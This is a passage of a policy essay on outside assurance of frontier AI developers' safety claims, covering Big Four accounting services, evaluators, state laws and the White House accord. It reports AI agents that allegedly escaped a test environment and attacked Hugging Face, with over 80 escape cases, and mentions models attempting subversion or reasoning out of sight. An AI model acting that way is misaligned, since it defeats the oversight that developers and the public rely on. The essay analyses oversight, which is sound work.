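The two kinds of firm could divide the work. Suppose M-4's developer claims that the model cannot carry out a defined set of cyberattacks without human help. The developer and the intended users would first agree on what M-4 would have to do to disprove the claim. An evaluator would then try to make M-4 do it and record every run. The assurer would check that the evaluator was independent, tested the version in use and that no runs were left out. It would also judge whether the results supported the claim, and then sign a conclusion.

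The evaluator could work as the assurer's expert or as a separate laboratory that the developer hires. The first arrangement is better for readers because the assurer would agree the scope of the tests with the evaluator, giving the developer less chance to narrow it. The evaluator would still need freedom to follow up surprises, and its report should describe how hard it tried. OpenAI advises evaluators who test safeguards to report the settings they tested, their attack strategy, their tools and their budget.

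Evaluators could object that an accountant's assurance engagement adds cost and a signature without adding knowledge about the model. If METR has already tested a model and explained its doubts, an accountant who understands the model less well is unlikely to improve on that work. The accountant's fee could have paid for more testing, and a one-sentence opinion might distract readers from METR's more informative doubts.

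Whether the objection is right depends on which errors the evaluator misses. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of safety claims are materially wrong and an evaluator catches 60% of those, leaving 8% of all claims wrong and undetected. Suppose also that spending the assurer's fee on extra testing instead would raise the catch rate to 65%, which would cut the undetected errors to 7%. If many of the missed errors were missing runs or false statements about training, an assurer might catch a quarter of them and cut the figure from 8% to 6%. If nearly all of them were abilities that the evaluator had failed to draw out, the assurer might catch only one in 20, leaving 7.6%, and the extra testing would be the better purchase.

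In METR's reviews, an assurer could have arranged more staff interviews and tried to trace Anthropic's computing estimates to original records, but it could not have settled whether Opus 4 reasons without writing its reasoning down. The combined form therefore makes most sense for claims that depend heavily on a developer's records, such as whether models have attempted subversion during internal use.

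For other claims, an evaluator could adopt some of the accountants' practices without hiring an accountant. It could name the intended users, fix the criteria before testing, state how much assurance it gives and insist on the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion. These steps would cost little compared with hiring a second firm, but readers would still have to rely on the evaluator's word that it had followed its own rules.

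## The Big Four's entry into AI assurance

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC all announced AI assurance services between June 2025 and August 2026. They have aimed these services mainly at companies that use AI, and much of the work would not end in a signed assurance report. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and OpenAI chose four specialist organisations, so neither developer picked a Big Four firm for this work.

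### The announcements, 2025 to 2026

*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025), published in the Financial Times on 2 June 2025, reported that three of the firms, Deloitte, EY and PwC, were preparing AI assurance services. PwC's American firm launched its service, Assurance for AI, the next day, and PwC (2025) called it the first of its kind. PwC Australia launched a version the same month, and PwC UK (2025) followed on 22 July.

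KPMG was not among the three firms in the Financial Times report, but its American firm announced four AI assurance services on 25 September 2025, according to *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025).

Most of EY's announcement of 7 April 2026 concerned AI that helps its own auditors, which is different from giving assurance about AI. *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network* (Bramwell, 2026) describes how EY is building AI agents into the software that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits. EY also announced services for clients, covering AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls, which it called an "expanded assurance offering" in a release for the Middle East.

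Deloitte (2026) announced its expanded "AI Controls and Assurance" services on 12 August.

### Which services end in a signed report

PwC UK separated assurance from its other AI work more clearly than the rest of the Big Four did. For the first time, it offered "formal independent assurance" over clients' AI controls, under standards from bodies such as the IAASB. It described its advice on AI governance and its testing of AI tools as separate services.

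| Firm | Advice, readiness checks and testing | Work that could end in a signed report | Standards or frameworks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC (US), June 2025 | Comparing a client's procedures with leading practice | "Independent assurance", form of report not stated | None specifically |
| PwC UK, July 2025 | Governance assessments; tests of accuracy, fairness and robustness | Assurance over AI controls | Standards from bodies such as the IAASB |
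| KPMG (US), September 2025 | Risk assessments, control testing, model validation, checks on AI changes that affect financial reporting | "Assurance and attestation" | SOC, FedRAMP, SWIFT, HITRUST |
| EY, April 2026 | Diagnostics, governance, help with assessing readiness | Not stated | None |
| Deloitte (US), August 2026 | Governance design, readiness assessments, model validation, redesign of controls | SOC reports and certifications | SOC |

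ISAE 3000 is the obvious IAASB standard for this work, though PwC UK does not name it. None of the announcements mentions agreed-upon procedures, but the "other related services" that PwC offers could include them. EY may also provide more assurance than its announcement suggests. Richard Jackson, who leads its work on AI in assurance, told the Journal of Accountancy that EY was updating its SOC reports and attestation services to cover an AI system from development to retirement.

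The frameworks KPMG names mostly concern security. FedRAMP, for example, is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and HITRUST certifies how organisations protect sensitive data. KPMG expects the trust services criteria behind SOC 2 to change to cover technologies such as AI. A SOC 2 report could then cover more of a developer's controls but still leave out dangerous capabilities.

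M-4's developer could probably get an opinion from PwC UK on the controls that kept the misuse classifier running, which is part of claim B. For claim A, the nearest service PwC UK lists is testing of AI performance, which it classes as advice. The developer could still ask for an opinion on the score, but PwC UK did not announce that service.

Selling both advisory and assurance work to one client can also create a self-review threat, for example if Deloitte redesigned a developer's controls and then examined them.

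### Who the customers are

PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* lists three situations in which a client might want AI assurance: it sells AI-enabled products to other businesses, its technology and risk executives want an independent view of their controls, or its board, auditors or regulators are asking questions. Deloitte addresses organisations that want to adopt AI and expand its use. KPMG's service in Singapore gives business leaders an independent assessment of the AI they build and use, and is "not a certification exercise", according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Trusted AI Assurance*.

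None of the announcements mentions frontier developers' safety reports. PwC's first situation could include OpenAI or Anthropic, since both sell AI to businesses, but PwC describes business customers' concerns as transparency and the risk of relying on a vendor. A business buying a customer-service model would want to know that its data is safe, but it may have no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

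Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that engagements on how an AI system functions are more likely at developers, while engagements at companies that use AI may focus more on governance. If so, the Big Four's current customers will mostly give them practice in governance engagements, but a frontier developer would also need assurance on how its systems function.

No Big Four assurance report on a frontier developer's safety claims had appeared in news coverage by the end of November 2026, though a firm could have signed one privately. Lack of experience with technology companies does not explain the absence, because three of the four firms already sign the EU's platform audits.

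The White House accord may create an opening for the Big Four, because it calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a developer's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. *Trump's AI Accord*, in National Law Review, points out that the accord names no auditors. PwC UK and KPMG already sell something close to an opinion on whether controls work. EY has started with advice, publishing *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) in November.

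### Why the firms want this work

Kissin compares AI assurance with a recent precedent, the revenue the Big Four earned when companies began paying for assurance on environmental and social figures. Large companies bought that assurance before the profession had finished writing dedicated standards for it, so the firms have reason to enter AI assurance early.

They also expect demand from regulation and insurance. Companies want confirmation that they are complying with new rules, and some insurers have begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools such as customer-service chatbots. An insurer that cannot test a chatbot itself might accept an assurance report as evidence when setting the premium. Deloitte cites its own survey, in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years but only 21% said they had mature governance for them. Deloitte sells governance services, so it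 has an interest in that gap looking large, though the gap may well be real.

Kissin reports that British government research found hundreds of firms supplying some form of AI assurance in the UK, with higher demand in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. But AI developers themselves supplied most of it, and some of the "assurance" was light advice or a check against a single law. The number of suppliers therefore greatly overstates how many firms give independent opinions. In discussing the government's plan for the sector, PwC UK lists a shortage of skilled people, a lack of widely accepted standards and limited access to information as obstacles to growth.

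Frontier developers would add little to this market. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, AAL-1 audits of 20 models a year would bring in at most $12 million, or $3 million for each of the Big Four if they shared the work equally. By contrast, thousands of banks, hospitals and retailers could each need an engagement on the AI they use. A firm would probably assign its few AI specialists to those customers, unless it valued the prestige of examining a frontier model or a law required developers to pay more.

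### EY's caution about assuring a model

Pragasen Morgan, EY's technology risk leader in the UK, told the Financial Times in June 2025 that the profession was still "quite a way" from "unequivocally giving assurance of an AI model", and that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance. His reasons were that an audit firm could face large liabilities if an AI product it had assured went wrong, and that models continue to take in data and change, so they will not always react in the same way to the same situation.

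PwC launched its service the day after Morgan's remarks appeared, but the two firms did not necessarily disagree. PwC UK's later formal assurance covered controls, and a control such as a monthly test is much easier to examine than everything a model might do.

Morgan also described unequivocal and complete assurance, which the standards do not require and which reasonable assurance does not provide even for a set of accounts. A developer can freeze M-4's weights, which removes one source of change, and an assurer can re-score saved answers without needing M-4 to repeat them. Morgan's objection is much stronger against an opinion that a model will behave safely in general. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much outside the test settings.

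His point about liability applies even to a narrow opinion, since people who read too much into it may sue the firm. EY did not sound much more certain in April 2026, when it called the difficulties of giving assurance on AI "dynamic and still emerging".

### Errors in the firms' own reports

While the firms were selling confidence in AI, all four published or delivered reports with errors that outsiders attributed to AI.

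Deloitte had to refund the Australian government in 2025 after AI-generated content appeared in a report the government had paid for, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. In November that year, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte study of health-care staffing for a Canadian provincial government cited made-up academic papers, some credited to researchers who said they had never worked together. The study also used false citations in its cost-effectiveness analysis. Deloitte Canada disputed that AI had written the report, stood by its recommendations, and said it was correcting a small number of citations that did not affect the findings.

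The other cases came from GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text and so benefits from finding it. In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty schemes after GPTZero found made-up statistics and references in it. EY Canada told Information Age that it took accuracy seriously and was reviewing how the report came to be published.

KPMG withdrew a study of AI agents the next month. GPTZero had found that only five of the study's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source, and that nearly half its claims were false, unsupported or credited to the wrong source. UBS, the National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said KPMG's descriptions of how they used AI were untrue or misleading. KPMG replied that it was reviewing the publication and expected its staff to check AI content against independent sources.

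GPTZero also found fake footnotes and claims it could not verify in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, according to the OECD incident summary *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026).

EY, KPMG and PwC published articles to attract business, and Deloitte's two reports were consulting work. None of these was an assurance report. An assurance engagement has stricter rules on evidence and review, and one partner is accountable for the conclusion, so it would be unfair to infer from this work that the firms' audit opinions are equally careless.

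The errors are still relevant because the firms are selling their skill at checking claims against sources. Checking two of KPMG's 45 citations at random would have had about a 99% chance of finding a faulty one (1 − 5/45 × 4/44). Apparently nobody made such a check, or nobody acted on the result. If an assurance team used AI to summarise M-4's test logs and made a similar mistake, its working papers could include a run that never happened. A developer considering one of these firms could ask who checks AI-written work against the original records, and request an example.

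### KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate

On 27 August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first Big Four firm to be certified to AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an AI product that KPMG developed, and does not qualify KPMG to certify other companies' AI.

The product went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions, and CFO Dive reports that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. KPMG also obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its own AI management in November 2025. The two certificates may reassure KPMG's customers about the AI it uses, but they are not evidence that KPMG can assess another company's model.

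Sensiba, an American accounting firm much smaller than the Big Four, announced in November that it had become one of the few accredited AIUC-1 assessors (Sensiba, 2026). Its auditors review an AI agent's code, settings and logs, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns the standard, attacks the agent with thousands of prompts. To qualify, Sensiba assessed Cresta, a customer-service platform, with AIUC watching.

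Accountants may do more of this work now that the AICPA has partnered with AIUC. Their joint offering, announced in October, is intended to provide a comprehensive review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai explains that it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. KPMG could also move into assessment later, since AIUC's co-founder spoke of a possible "broader assurance relationship" between the two companies.

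### Scale and liability

Large firms could bring more staff than specialist evaluators have, and more money to pay for mistakes. Deloitte alone has about 470,000 people. NPR describes outside evaluators as facing a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess. A firm that can afford to lose a developer as a client should find it easier to refuse a narrow scope.

But few of those 470,000 people could test a frontier model. The Financial Times analysed more than 50,000 Big Four job advertisements in six English-speaking countries (*Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors*, The Irish Times). Jobs requiring AI skills made up almost 7% of advertisements in 2025, up from less than 2% in 2022, while audit jobs made up just under 3%. One advertisement can cover several vacancies, so these are not shares of people hired. The few jobs that called for experience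 in both auditing and AI mostly involved building AI tools for auditors. PwC's global chair, Mohamed Kande, said the firm wanted to hire "hundreds and hundreds" of AI engineers but could not find them.

Liability cover is also smaller than the brand names suggest. KPMG says its member firms are legally separate and its central international company does not serve clients. EY has a similar structure. Someone harmed after relying on one member firm's opinion could not assume that the whole network would pay. No firm could cover the losses from a catastrophe. If a firm could pay $2 billion and M-4 contributed to $50 billion of damage, the victims would recover at most 4% of their losses from the assurer.

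The threat of a $2 billion loss could still make a firm careful. It could also make the firm refuse to assess difficult claims, or write an opinion too narrow to be of much use.

### Concentration in a few firms

The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against a handful of entities controlling oversight. Conflicts of interest could narrow the choice among the Big Four even further. If two of the firms had sales alliances with M-4's developer and a third had designed its controls, only one could examine M-4 without a serious conflict.

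One advantage of having only one candidate firm is that the developer could not shop around for a friendlier opinion. But a developer unhappy with that firm might drop a voluntary engagement, and readers who doubted the firm's work would have no other firm of similar size to ask for a second opinion.

Concentration also makes assurers more likely to miss the same errors. If two firms each miss 30% of material errors and their mistakes are independent, 9% of those errors will get past both, but that share could approach 30% if the firms use the same methods and follow the same industry guidance. The first platform audits gave some support for this concern, since large firms withheld conclusions for similar reasons while a smaller firm did not.

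Small firms would not automatically solve the problem. They may depend more on each client, and hundreds of suppliers may compete on price. The rules could also become so expensive to meet that only large firms can comply. Desai, whose own firm competes with the Big Four, warns that an assurance process too costly for smaller AI developers would leave gaps in the market.

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could limit concentration by capping how many of them each assurer may examine. If there were five developers and the cap were two, at least three assurers would be needed. The cap would also have to apply to the evaluators that assurers hire, or three accounting firms could all rely on the same laboratory.

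## Laws and pledges that call for outside auditors

So far, frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders review their safety claims. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Other laws and pledges mention outside auditors or evaluators but require less.

| Instrument | Who may do the work | What they examine | Criteria | Who sees the report | What follows a bad report |
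|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Compliance with the law's main section, and internal controls | That section and the developer's own framework | The public and two state offices, with redactions | Possible fines for the breaches it describes |
| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Registered auditors, including accountants | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | The state law concerned | The company examined | Nothing under this law |
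| California SB 813 (rules due by 2028) | Organisations that the state designates | The risks of an AI system | The organisation's own methods, which the state considers before designating it | Not stated | Nothing automatic |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No duty to have an audit | – | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | The model's systemic risks | Largely the developer's own risk tiers | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's report | The developer must consider it when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
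| White House accord | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | Whether safety controls work | Apparently left open | A board committee oversees the findings | The developer's own teams address the risks |

Neither the three state laws on auditing nor the EU Code sets a level of assurance, so an auditor could do much less work than readers expect and still meet the requirement.

### Illinois

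Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The required audit is very close to an assurance engagement because an independent third party examines the developer's compliance with stated requirements, has a right to the evidence it reasonably needs, and signs a written report that the public and the state can rely on.

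The Illinois Act limits the audit to Section 10, which requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a report with each new model. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could find full compliance at a developer that had hidden a serious incident from the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

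Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in nearly the same words as California's SB 53. This could make the audit broader than a check that the required documents were published. If M-4 solved 21 cyber tasks but its safety report gives 12, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to consider whether the developer broke the ban. An auditor who checked only for publication might never re-score the test.

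Under the law, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law does not name a standard-setter. American accountants ordinarily use the first phrase for the rules on auditing financial statements, which would be of little help in assessing a misuse classifier. An accountant would probably apply the AICPA's attestation standards instead, while a specialist evaluator could argue that its own methods are best practice. Readers comparing two developers would then also have to compare the auditors' methods, which each audit report must at least describe.

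If the auditor is an accountant, the developer will probably have to sign an assertion that it complied, because the AICPA's rules on compliance work require one. A developer that refused could lose its auditor and face a fine for having no audit. So although the law doesn't mention assertions, it gives developers a reason to sign one.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer "substantially complied", a phrase the IAASB considers too vague for management's own claims. Suppose M-4's developer skipped requirement 9, which is to test internal versions before employees use them. One auditor might still find substantial compliance because the developer met the other 13 requirements, while another might consider this test too important to miss. Readers could at least judge for themselves, since the auditor must describe every material deviation, explain the reasons for it and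 include any recommendations for improvement.

The independence rule bars financial interests between auditor and developer, and fees that depend on the result, but does not mention other business between them. If "financial interest" means only ownership, a consulting firm that earns large sums from selling a developer's products could still audit that developer.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. The officials who could act on the findings may therefore see less than the auditor, which has access to everything it reasonably needs.

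A bad report gives the attorney general evidence, but it does not stop a release or oblige the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest the audit rule covers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

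### California

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the state from 2029. Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so an audit of claim C would probably count. A check of M-4's score in claim A might not count unless it was part of a wider examination of compliance.

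AB 1405 is the only law in the table that names the AICPA's attestation standards. A licensed accountant who follows them, along with the AICPA's ethics code and California's accountancy law, automatically meets the law's independence rules. The accountant's report also meets its content rules if it addresses the required subject matter. Other auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", where suitable ones exist, and detailed rules in the law itself. For example, they may not examine their own work or assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility at the client for the subject being audited in the previous 12 months.

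None of these state laws mentions ISAE 3000, but AB 1405 requires auditors to tell the state which standards they use. Its list of possible sources for those standards includes international assurance standard-setters, which would cover the IAASB.

A law can name the AICPA's standards without guaranteeing that the auditor will give an opinion. AB 1405 requires a report to give the "results of the audit" but does not clearly rule out agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant reports findings without giving a conclusion. A developer might therefore pay a registered accountant to carry out ten easy checks, receive satisfactory findings on all of them, and tell customers that it has had an AI audit.

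The state agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the violation. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the rules, it instead refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. By 2028, the same state agency must decide how organisations apply, what qualifies them and when they lose the status. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency should align its criteria with existing "audit and assurance standards" where practicable. It should also accept "assurance engagements" done for similar purposes if they meet the law's requirements. An ISAE 3000 report might therefore count, although the law does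 not name the standard.

*SB 813*, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes an earlier version of the bill that included both a state commission on AI standards and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither, but it requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could still produce suitable criteria, but the law doesn't require anyone to adopt them.

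California's older law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither requires an independent audit. SB 53 requires large developers to report how far they involved outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by reporting that it involved none.

### Evaluators in the EU and the White House accord

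The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them, NPR reports. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, however, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

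This is model testing, and it could give an assurer useful evidence. But the Code does not ask the evaluator for an opinion on whether the developer's safety report is correct. For example, an evaluator might get M-4 to complete 21 tasks without checking why the developer reported 12.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser still. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The wording allows either, though the two do different work. An auditor in the accountants' sense would conclude whether the company's controls worked over a period, measured against set criteria, while an evaluator might spend a week attacking one model and publish its findings.

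OpenAI is already relying on this flexibility. According to ITPro, it says its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Apollo's review of OpenAI's safeguards fits that description, but Goodfire's help with debugging models fits less well. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether the four projects together fulfil the pledge.

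### The FRONTIER Act and Virginia's study

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the Act was still a proposal in mid-September 2026 and that OpenAI was backing it by then.

Under the Illinois law, a developer may comply with a federal law instead if the state designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that relied on embedded evaluators who tested models but never examined the company's compliance might not qualify. The White House accord presumably would not qualify either, because it is voluntary.

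Virginia is at an earlier stage. In April 2026, its legislature told a joint commission on technology to study whether independent verification organisations for AI would be feasible, and to report by 1 November. Brown lists the questions the commission must consider, including whether metrics for risk exist and how people currently test safeguards. These are largely questions about criteria and evidence, and Brown argues that the commission should start from the answers already in ISAE 3000. The standard explains how to judge whether a metric is suitable, but it does not provide the metrics themselves.

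Even a compulsory evaluation may change little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix deficiencies. Illinois's published reports partly serve to inform outsiders, but the state does not require companies to fix deficiencies.

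### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the 31-page filing, which accuses OpenAI of "misleading statements to consumers and the public". Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

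IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. California alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that unsafe testing created a public nuisance. The article does not mention SB 53's ban on false statements.

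OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court had ruled on the allegations when the coverage appeared.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation, so a court would have to find 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct may be the larger threat.

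An assurer could have examined OpenAI's statements about testing. A developer might assert, for example, that no agent left its test environment between January and June, apart from listed incidents. The assurer would test the barriers and compare the list with network logs. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint cites more than 80 cases in which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests, according to what the company told state officials. An assurer who knew of those cases would have had to ask about them before accepting a general statement that testing was secure.

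### How liability changes the value of assurance

Legal penalties give developers a reason to pay for assurance, but a weak one if the penalties are small. Suppose a safety claim has a 20% chance of being materially false, and the state would discover and prove half of such cases. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000 (20% × 50% × $1 million). Even an audit certain to catch the error would save only that much in fines, while Brundage and colleagues put the price of their lowest level of audit at $300,000 or more. If the developer also stood to lose $50 million in profits, the expected cost would rise by $5 million, far more than the price of such an audit.

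A clean opinion can also help a developer defend itself. Illinois and California both excuse false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported an incorrect score after a careful assurer had confirmed it would have a better defence than one that never checked it.

This protection also gives developers a reason to choose a lenient assurer. If any clean opinion were a complete defence, a developer would do best to buy one from the least demanding assurer, and people harmed by the false statement could end up worse off than if there had been no audit. SB 813 partly avoids this problem. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can examine what the auditor did before deciding how much the audit counts.

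An unfavourable report has the opposite effect, because a developer that repeats a figure its assurer has rejected would struggle to claim good faith. A developer that suspects a problem might therefore avoid commissioning one, so voluntary assurance would be least common for the most doubtful claims. A compulsory audit removes that choice, which is perhaps the best argument for the Illinois approach.

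### Whether laws should name professional standards

The Illinois law refers to "best practices" without naming standards, so two auditors may interpret the phrase differently. If the law named ISAE 3000 and the AICPA's attestation standards, and required reasonable assurance, readers would know roughly how much work supported each report. Naming the standards would also settle what an auditor does when evidence is missing or management will not sign.

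Shared standards might also save developers money. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. If several states accepted the same kind of report, a developer could reuse much of the work from one engagement in all of them.

California has considered naming assurance standards in another field, greenhouse-gas emissions. Its Air Resources Board, which is implementing a law on companies' emissions, proposed a list of acceptable standards that included the AICPA's and ISAE 3000. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA comments on assurance standards for California climate law* reports that the AICPA also wanted additional minimum requirements for all assurance providers. The AICPA has an interest because its members sell this work, but a minimum for everyone would also stop weak providers from undercutting careful ones. The comparison with AI is limited because emissions already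 have recognised measurement protocols.

**Cost.** Opponents can object to the cost to both the state and developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run the auditor register, based on an earlier version of the bill. The final law funds the register through fees. If 500 auditors shared a cost of $5 million, each would pay $10,000 a year, but if there were only 50, each would pay $100,000, and a small non-profit might give up compliance work. The cost to developers is a weaker objection where the law covers only the largest ones. An audit at $600,000, the top of the range for the lowest level, would take about 0.12% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million.

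A law that accepted only AICPA reports would generally force specialist evaluators to work through accounting firms. NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so excluding them would be a serious loss. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body quoted by Brown, wants a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". AB 1405 names accountants' standards without excluding everyone else, but its separate treatment of accountants still gives them an advantage, because they can rely on rules they already know while others must prove themselves under new ones. ISAE 3000 would be easier to open to both groups, provided that someone other than the evaluator checked whether the evaluator's ethics and quality rules were demanding enough.

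The AICPA's sustainability sections would take effect more than three years after it proposed them, while Anthropic's safety policy went through five versions in eight months. A law tied to a fixed list of dangerous-capability tests would soon be out of date. But the professional standards do not need rewriting for each new model, because they mainly govern how an assurer plans the work, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion.

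The objection about speed therefore applies much more strongly to writing technical criteria into law than to naming ISAE 3000. A legislature could fix the procedure and let a public body update the criteria, provided it published a reason for each change. Developers might prefer to write the criteria themselves. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could move faster than a legislature, but its criteria would need close scrutiny for neutrality, because the companies being tested would have helped to set them.
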